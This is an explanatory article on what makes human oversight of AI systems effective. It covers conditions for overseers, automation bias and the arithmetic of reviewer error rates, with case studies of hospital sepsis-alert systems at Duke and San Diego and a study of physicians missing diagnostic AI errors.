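# Assigning AI Oversight to People Able to Perform It

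## What an AI overseer needs in order to be effective

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system in use and intervening when its outputs or actions create a risk. Hospitals, insurers, banks and public agencies practise some form of it, and some laws require it, such as the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems. Usually, an AI system produces a diagnosis, a score or a driving manoeuvre, and a named person watches, with permission to step in. However, that person may not be able to oversee the system effectively.

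The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it or places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work and assigns a person, the overseer, to oversee it. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's output. An overseer needs an escalation path, which is a set route for passing problems they cannot settle to someone who can.

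*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight is nominal when a person is assigned to it on paper, whether or not that person can detect and prevent harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes much the same distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), between involvement that improves outcomes and a "symbolic gesture".

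A hospital might use AI to flag bleeding in head CT scans and have a radiologist sign off every result. The radiologist will correct some of the AI's mistakes if they have the scan open, a few minutes to look at it and the authority to rewrite the report. But a radiologist who sees only the AI's summary, and has sixty more to sign before the end of the shift, will mostly approve the AI's reports unchanged, even though the hospital can show an inspector the same paperwork.

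### Four conditions

What separates the two radiologists? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it.
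- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected.

Each condition is necessary, so an overseer who has three of them still fails.

A radiologist who notices a bleed that the AI missed, is wide awake and wants to fix the report still lacks causal power if the software files the AI's version regardless. Sterz and colleagues call choices that have no effect "pseudo-options", and give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. How much power an overseer needs depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard an output and report the problem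 to the provider. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

An overseer who lacks only epistemic access can override the system but does not know when to. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch them. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

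Call workers at a child-welfare hotline caught many of the cases that their screening tool had underrated, because they had other information about the families. The tool sometimes showed a wrongly computed risk score, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the workers' decisions with the correct scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers referred for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

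An overseer needs self-control, which the job itself can take away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a task so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. This overseer has the controls, would understand the danger on seeing it and means well, but still misses the moment when intervention is needed. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect.

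An overseer most plainly lacks fitting intentions when they mean harm, as when a racist reviewer uses the override to push down applicants of colour. More often, the wrong intention comes from the employer. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management's targets rewarded volume. EDPS reads this as a failure of intentions alone, since the staff had in theory both the power and the understanding to override. That seems too simple, because real failures seldom involve only one missing condition, and a target that rewards speed also takes away the time staff need to understand a case.

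Experimental evidence also suggests that an employer's interests influence overseers' decisions. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

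Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions because it works through them. A competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, distinguish two kinds of competent overseer: domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, and oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. But expertise does not make up for a badly designed job. When Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds an answer, many tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

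The definitions use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, since effectiveness comes in degrees and not every context requires the same level of knowledge or power. That is reasonable, but it leaves the deployer to decide how much is enough. For simple decisions, the arithmetic below gives a minimum.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

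Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, an overseer who lacks one of them is ineffective and is also the wrong person to blame. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, reach a similar place by way of a rule from earlier engineering research on human–machine systems:

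ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability here is the skill, information and time a person needs to recognise a problem and act on it. Authority is permission to override, stop or change what the AI system does. Responsibility is what the person must answer for. An overseer should have authority only over what they are able to handle, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over.

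When an overseer's authority exceeds their ability, the deployer has given an override to someone who cannot use it well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a driver with final authority over an automated car who has lost track of the road, or whose driving skills have faded from disuse. They also describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the AI's recommendations. Such people may let the system's errors through, or may step in and make things worse. Ability depends on time as well as skill, so even a skilled driver is less able to intervene when the car alerts them only at the last second. The deployer can correct the mismatch by giving the person more time, training and information, or by narrowing what they may decide.

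An overseer whose responsibility exceeds their authority answers for outcomes they had no permission to change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this person a scapegoat, and the position resembles what other writers call a moral crumple zone. This is unfair to the overseer, and it probably makes the next failure more likely because the overseer is blamed instead of the people who could have changed the system.

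The only mismatch the rule permits is an overseer with more ability than authority. A nurse, for example, may see that an alert is wrong but have no permission to dismiss it. This does the nurse no wrong as long as nobody blames them, but their knowledge is wasted unless they have a way to escalate the problem. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore calls for a formal way to settle disagreements, with a tie-breaker and, where necessary, a route to senior management. It also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Operators who expect to be punished for stopping the system cannot use that authority in practice.

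### Three layers of oversight

Someone who reviews one output at a time cannot see some risks. A radiologist who sees forty scans a day has little chance of noticing that the AI's accuracy has fallen by three percentage points since the hospital replaced its scanner, or that it misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers.

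| Layer | What the overseer watches | Typical intervention | Who could do it in the head CT example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, before they cause harm | Override an output or halt the system | A radiologist who corrects the report on one patient |
| Systemic | Patterns over many cases, such as declining accuracy | Retrain or redesign the system, or restrict its use | A clinical safety officer who reviews error trends |
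| Compliance | Whether use of the system meets legal and contractual duties | Enforce those duties | A compliance officer who uses patient reports to require retraining |

The layers require different people. Real-time oversight of scans needs someone who can read scans quickly. The safety officer does not need to read scans but must understand error rates and how AI performance drifts over time. The compliance officer must know the hospital's obligations and have the authority to enforce them. A deployer that gives all three jobs to the radiologist has probably broken the rule about ability and authority, although Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles. In their example, the radiologist uses the AI tool, overrides its mistakes and reports odd patterns to the systemic layer.

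An overseer who detects a risk they cannot reduce escalates it to another layer of oversight, where someone can suspend the system for a group of patients or take the matter to the provider. Adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight. When Gaube and colleagues tested their documentation template on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

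### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It can lead to an error of omission, where the person fails to act because the system gave no warning, or an error of commission, where the person acts on a wrong output. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system works well. Checking a reliable system rarely reveals a problem, so it is rational for people to focus on other things, and if nothing bad happens for a while, the carelessness becomes a habit.

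Expertise offers limited protection against an AI's errors. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

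One partial remedy is to have the overseer reach a view before seeing the AI's output, though Sterz and colleagues note that forcing people to think first makes them like the system less. Explanations are a less certain remedy. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations that came with simple, readable explanations significantly lowered the accuracy of their choices.

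People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, calls this under-reliance and calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. Discussions of oversight tend to focus on over-reliance, and the harm from under-reliance is easy to miss unless one counts the cases.

### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

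Suppose an AI system makes a yes/no decision, such as bleed or no bleed, and is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer looks at every output. The detection rate, h, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly replaces. The errors that remain at the end are the AI errors that the reviewer missed, e(1 − h), and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

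e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without the reviewer it would be e. The reviewer removes eh and adds (1 − e)f, and so helps only when eh is larger than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is

e > f/(h + f)

Take a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly replaces 5% of its correct outputs. The break-even point is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%. For every 1,000 decisions:

| AI error rate | AI errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Final error rate |
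|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 14% |
| 10% | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 5.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in the top and bottom rows. But because most of the 2% system's outputs are already correct, the reviewer has few errors to catch and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, which nearly triples the error rate.

The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, so replacing a wrong output always gives the right one, that the reviewer sees every case, and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. The last assumption is often false in medicine, where a missed bleed is usually far worse than a false alarm. In the bottom row, the reviewer catches 10 errors and creates 49, so the review still reduces total harm if each error caught would have done more than 4.9 times as much harm as each error created.

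The formula also holds h and f fixed while the AI improves, but there are good reasons to doubt that h stays constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses the limits of human review of AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so better accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to find. Paying reviewers for accuracy does not easily solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if a reviewer's pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of keeping the reviewer trying grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. (The proof assumes no false overrides, so its reviewer can be useless but never harmful.) Consistent with this, Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an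 effect that came from the more experienced recruiters.

If the detection rate in the example falls from 50% to 25%, the break-even point rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. A reviewer who trusts the system more may also make fewer false overrides, and the break-even point depends only on the ratio of h to f. At the extreme, the reviewer never overrides anything, so both rates are zero, the final error rate is the AI's own, and the oversight is purely nominal.

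In two studies, people checking an AI's output missed or accepted most of its errors. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with some errors planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if the task were yes/no and every objection became an override, the experts would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 18.5% of the time. In practice, they rarely revised their own ratings, even when they had noticed a problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that participants overrode 35.1% of incorrect recommendations and kept 81.6% of correct ones, for a final accuracy of 66.1%. Those figures imply that the AI alone was right about two-thirds of the time, so the overrides did not improve accuracy.

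A single score would hide all this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues for measuring people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. A count of overrides alone can also mislead. With the 2% system, the reviewer above makes 59 overrides per 1,000 decisions, which looks diligent, but 49 of them are mistakes.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when the human was better alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Two of the experiments used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone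 scored 55% and the combination 69%. On classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. These are mostly laboratory tasks with AI systems that are now old, but stronger systems would outperform people at more tasks.

Averages hide large differences between individuals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats this explanation for their success as only suggestive, because the sample was 62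 judges. Still, the judges all held the same office and authority, so neither could be used to identify which of them should have been overriding the algorithm.

Whether someone is fit to oversee an AI system therefore depends on both the person and the system. A person who is fit to oversee one system can be unfit to oversee a better one, even if their skills have not declined. Upgrading the AI changes the job of the reviewers who stay, so EDPS asks organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system.

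The deployer can keep the reviewer but change which cases they see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A single answer goes through automatically, and a person chooses when there are several. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 20% of the cases it hands over. The reviewer who made the 2% system worse would cut the error rate on those cases from 20% to 14%. The gain depends on the AI identifying its own hard cases, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably judge the limits of their own capabilities.

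## Sepsis alerts and the choice of who receives them

Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can lead to organ failure. Without treatment, it can kill more than 30% of patients, according to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. Hospitals treat it with a "bundle" of blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics and, for some patients, fluids, several of which are due within three hours. A Massachusetts General Hospital record in the trial registry ISRCTN cites a study in which each hour of delay in finishing the bundle was associated with a 4% increase in risk-adjusted mortality.

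Doctors often cannot tell who has sepsis. It has no universally accepted definition, and *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) notes that US experts reviewing patient cases often disagreed on the diagnosis. A prediction model uses the electronic record (vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, medical history) to estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next few hours. Someone gets an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold.

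The person who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether a patient who may still look well needs treatment now. Most alerts are false. At the thresholds that Duke University Hospital and UC San Diego chose for their models, about one alert in five was right. The recipient can catch false alarms but gets no alert for a patient the model misses. When there are too many false alarms, staff start to dismiss all alerts, which is known as alarm fatigue.

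### Duke's rapid response nurses

An earlier warning system at Duke had already caused severe alarm fatigue. It showed a pop-up in the electronic record whenever a simple score suggested that a patient was deteriorating. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that the system generated 175,357 alerts in 12 months at two hospitals, with more than 100 in a day for some patients. Frontline nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

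In November 2018 the hospital launched Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model for its emergency department. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain that after the pop-ups, the team doubted whether frontline staff should receive alerts at all. They chose the rapid response nurses, a small group with critical-care experience who look after patients throughout the hospital. One of them carried a tablet on each 12-hour shift and worked through these steps:

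1. The model scores every adult in the emergency department each hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.
2. The nurse sees a red card for each patient with a risk score above 60%, and a black card for each patient who meets the criteria.
3. The nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every red or black card.
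4. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. Without that confirmation, the nurse cannot move anyone to the treatment list.
5. For patients on the treatment list, the nurse tracks the bundle for six hours and chases whatever is late.

The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis, and at first could not dismiss an alert either. Even a patient who plainly did not have sepsis stayed on the triage list until the physician agreed by phone. So although the team described the nurse's job as triage, it was mainly the threshold that kept physicians from getting too many calls. The team set it aiming for no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour, the most one nurse could handle. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk.

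The fifth step may matter as much as the prediction. Duke's clinicians thought most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up after someone had recognised the problem. Before the launch, 90% of emergency patients with sepsis had blood cultures taken within three hours, but only 62% got antibiotics in that time, and 51% got all three of cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. A nurse who follows up on late antibiotics could improve those figures even if the model were mediocre.

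Rapid response nurses and emergency physicians had barely dealt with each other, so the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building contacts between them in the four weeks before launch. Sendak and colleagues estimated that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time.

### The phone call

In early 2019, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Four of the 15 had helped to design the system, so the group probably leaned in its favour, but many of the 15 still found the calls difficult.

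Physicians wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient who did not look septic, and the nurses could not tell them. The model's scores come without explanations. Its developers had put little weight on explanations, partly because the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever the cause. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response team, said in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses' responsibility exceeded their authority and ability, because they had to answer to higher-ranking physicians for a judgement they had not made and could not inspect.

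The nurses coped by reading the patient's chart before calling so that they could present a clinical case, a step the designers had not planned for. They also grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and began by asking whether it was a good time. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who worked with the Duke team, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this "repair work" in their report *Repairing Innovation*. Data & Society, which published the report, describes such work as often hidden and undervalued.

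The chart review probably helped the physicians more than an automatic explanation would have, since it gave them facts about the patient. But it has a weakness as oversight, because someone preparing to defend an alert looks for evidence that supports it, and Sarro said the nurses gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call". A good check on a model that is wrong four times out of five would start by looking for reasons to doubt the alert.

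Without real explanations, staff also made up their own. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched the record for keywords. One doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians, advice that encourages automation bias.

Because physicians outranked them, the nurses had limited options when they disagreed. "I don't try to argue with them," one told Sandhu and colleagues. "They are the physician." The nurse had a good reason to defer, since the physician could examine the patient and the nurse saw only a screen. But deferring meant the alert went no further than the first person the nurse reached. If the physician was wrong to say no, the nurse could do little except keep watching the patient's record.

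The call also used up some of the model's warning time. A physician who was resuscitating someone might be out of reach for an hour or two. Nurses who were unsure about a high-risk score with little supporting evidence often waited for more results before calling, although the model was already accurate in the first hour of a visit. Half of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis met the criteria within about two hours of arriving, so an hour's wait could cancel the benefit of an early alert.

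Physicians also complained that the calls interrupted them and often contained nothing new. One had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later. The model takes clinicians' own orders as inputs, so its alerts partly reflect what they already suspect. In the same interviews, a physician described at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. Some physicians feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. But physicians also said that a call from a person got their attention, whereas they tended to ignore pop-ups.

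Based on the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment. This gave nurses authority over the cases they could best judge from the chart and removed the calls that physicians found most pointless. An earlier change had the nurse phone the patient's bedside nurse directly about late treatments, instead of passing the message through a charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift.

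Duke's nurses could only recommend treatment, but in other hospitals an alert can turn into an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was told by his charge nurse to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman because the AI had flagged sepsis. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart had the skill and information to catch the error, but the physician, who had the authority to settle the disagreement, learned of it only by chance.

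It is unclear whether Sepsis Watch helped patients. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed it, says the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle as reported to Medicare, the federal health insurer. That cannot refer to the 51% above, because doubling it would exceed 100%, so the claim must rest on a different measure or group of patients. Compliance is also a weak stand-in for survival. Ford (2025), in *The effect of severe sepsis and septic shock management bundle (SEP-1) compliance*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found no good evidence linking compliance with Medicare's bundle to lower mortality. As of January 2024, more than five years after the launch, the researchers behind a rival system in San Diego knew of no published results on outcomes for Duke's patients.

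### COMPOSER in San Diego

UC San Diego Health sent sepsis alerts from its COMPOSER model to the ordinary nurses in its two emergency departments. The model went live on 7 December 2022, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next 145 days with the 705 days before. The alert appears when someone opens the patient's chart, and the team picked nurses because they open charts often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and might not open a given patient's chart for a while.

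The alert lists the main factors behind the score, so a San Diego nurse could tell a doctor who asked what was behind it. The nurse chooses one of three responses: no infection is suspected, treatment or tests are already in progress, or the nurse will notify the physician immediately. The last option lets the nurse message the physician from the alert.

Nurses received few alerts, about 235 a month in total, or 1.65 each. One reason is that COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when the data look unlike anything in its training. Earlier work by the same group found that this cut false alarms by 75%. Nurses left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered and said they would notify the physician immediately for more than half.

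Unlike Duke's nurses in the first months, these nurses could stop an alert on their own. If they answered that they suspected no infection, the system sent no alerts about that patient for eight hours. Some of those patients did have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with sepsis and average symptoms would wait 14.5 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse had suspected no infection, and 7.7 hours if the nurse had notified the physician. Part of that gap must come from differences between the patients, since people who look less ill get antibiotics later with or without an alert, but it gives some idea of how long a mistaken override can delay treatment.

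The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of them after the launch. Of those 1,152, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model predicted 11.4%, based on earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to 22 fewer deaths. Completion of the bundle was also higher than expected, at 53.4% compared with 48.4%.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 22 lives:

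- **The forecast does much of the work.** Before the launch, mortality was 10.3%, so it actually fell by 0.8 points, or about nine deaths. The rest depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The plausible range for that prediction ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, and the observed 9.5% is only just outside it.
- **There was no comparison group.** Both departments switched on the alert at the same time, so nobody can say what the same winter would have looked like without it.
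- **Only one site improved significantly.** Deaths fell at the "safety net" hospital, which serves many poorer patients. The other site, a specialist referral centre, showed no significant change in mortality, although its bundle compliance rose too.
- **The alert could change who counted as septic.** The study identified sepsis partly by whether staff had ordered blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics. An alert that prompts staff to do both for milder cases would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The count did rise, from about 7.2 patients a day to 7.9, but the later period was mostly winter, and the patients were about as ill on average as before.

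The number of alerts is another reason to doubt that they saved 22 people. At 235 a month, COMPOSER produced about 1,100 alerts in the period. If one in five was right, as in earlier tests, about 225 of the flagged patients had sepsis. At the expected death rate, about 26 of them would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Perhaps the alerts were more accurate in use, or the patients they flagged were at unusually high risk. Or perhaps training and publicity made staff more watchful about every patient, a possibility Boussina and colleagues raise. They did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

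### Epic's model and TREWS

Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software at both Duke and San Diego, also sells its own sepsis model, which hospitals across the United States adopted. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on past records at the University of Michigan. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in that test the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right. Amusa and colleagues report that it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Epic has since released a second version that it says performs better.

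When 12% of alerts are correct, a recipient checks about eight patients to find one with sepsis. At the 20% of Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER, the recipient checks five, which is better but still much the same job, though the studies counted different patients in different settings. The larger problem is that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, whereas COMPOSER's threshold was set to miss about a fifth. Even a highly skilled nurse cannot triage an alert that never arrives, so a deployer has to decide whether the model is good enough before deciding who should receive its alerts.

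A mediocre model may still be of some use to the right person. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag in the record also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. This appears to be the small trial of Epic's score that Boussina and colleagues mention as a rare success. A pharmacist is a sensible recipient if the main delay is in getting the drug to the patient. However, the control group had neither the flag nor the pharmacist, so the trial does not show which of them helped.

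The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is the usual counterexample to Epic's sepsis alert. A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. TREWS flagged sepsis in 6,877 of them before anyone had started antibiotics. Mortality in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician acted on the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

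All of those 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt and slow responses to the same system. The result fits the idea that an alert helps only when someone acts on it. But a clinician who responds quickly may also be less busy, or may have a patient whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat, and either would lower mortality even without the software. The study also doesn't support choosing nurses over doctors to receive alerts, since both used TREWS.

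### How much the recipient matters

The Duke and San Diego results are weaker evidence for crediting the nurses than they seem. Duke's failed pop-ups had also gone to nurses. With Sepsis Watch, Duke instead assigned a nurse with critical-care training to the task for a whole shift. That nurse received far fewer alerts, from a better model, and had a phone line to the person who could act. The old system had produced about 480 alerts a day across two hospitals. Sepsis Watch flagged about 21 patients a day in one emergency department, and COMPOSER sent about 8 alerts a day across two emergency departments. The lower volume alone could explain why the nurses stopped ignoring the alerts.

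The two San Diego sites had the same model and the same kind of recipient, but only one had a significant fall in deaths. The difference was due either to something local or to chance. The safety-net hospital may have had more late treatment to correct. Similarly, several Duke physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that Sepsis Watch would be more useful in hospitals with fewer resources or a poor record on sepsis than in their own department.

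A good recipient can still contribute in two ways that a better model cannot replace. The first is filtering alerts. The San Diego nurses passed on about 55% of alerts, and if those had included every correct one, the share of alerts reaching physicians that were correct would have risen from 20% to about 37%. The nurses fell short of this best case because they marked some patients with sepsis as uninfected. The second is follow-up, which Duke made part of the job and which nurses can do only if they have time.

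Newer trials have mixed results, and most of them change several things at once. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an October 2026 review of nursing research, includes a randomised trial of a septic-shock alert that made no difference to how many patients got the target treatment (39.0% in one arm and 38.9% in the other). The review also covers a more encouraging study, in which an alert about deteriorating patients triggered a short meeting between nurse and physician. Among patients close to the alert threshold, the share who needed an escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert and meeting. The meeting avoids the problem at Duke, where a nurse had to reach a busy physician and persuade them by phone. But these patients were deteriorating for many reasons besides sepsis, and the study tested the alert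 and the meeting only in combination.

Sending information straight to physicians can also change what they do. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial in which physicians who received AI feedback on their sepsis care reached 82.9% compliance with the bundle, compared with 70.1% for those who did not. Admissions to intensive care and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly, but a trial of 301 patients could easily have missed a modest effect. NEJM Journal Watch describes a much larger trial on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, in which a simple alert went to the nurse and the physician together. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of alerting nurses from the effect of alerting physicians.

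Columbia University designed a pair of trials to test who should receive sepsis alerts. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes a completed trial of alerts sent to nurses, to the clinicians who prescribe treatment, and to both. Its enrolment target was 25,668 patients, according to PlainTrial, and a sister trial randomised 12,284 inpatients among four groups. Because the alert rule is the same throughout, a difference between the groups could be attributed to who received the alerts. However, the rule is a basic one that relies on signs of inflammation, and the nurses in the trial are not a dedicated team. A null result would therefore count against the idea that nurses are better recipients than physicians, but it would not show whether Duke's arrangement, in which one trained nurse watches the whole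 department, is worth its cost.

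## Physicians expected to catch diagnostic AI errors

Some hospital AI systems propose a diagnosis, grade a scan or draft the patient's record, and hospitals rely on a physician to notice when the output is wrong. In experiments with faulty AI advice, physicians have missed many of the errors, even though they have years of training, can often examine the patient and have the authority to reject the AI's answer. How many they miss depends on the kind of error and on the physician.

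### An AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that got steadily worse. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still training under supervision, and only 11 were experienced.

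Participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then worked through four blocks of ten recordings. The AI's answers were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave their own answer and said how confident they were, and only then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the AI. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors.

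Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed one of these tests in every block. In the first, when the AI was good, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, when the AI was bad, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its answers.

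Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' accuracy there equals the share of AI errors they caught. They corrected 58% of the errors and accepted 42%. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

Few people noticed the decline. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and when asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it. The published procedure mentions no feedback after each answer, so the main sign of trouble was how often the AI disagreed with the participant. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the ten recordings in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. It is understandable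 that few people would conclude from the first three blocks that the system was failing, but the disagreement in the last block was much easier to notice.

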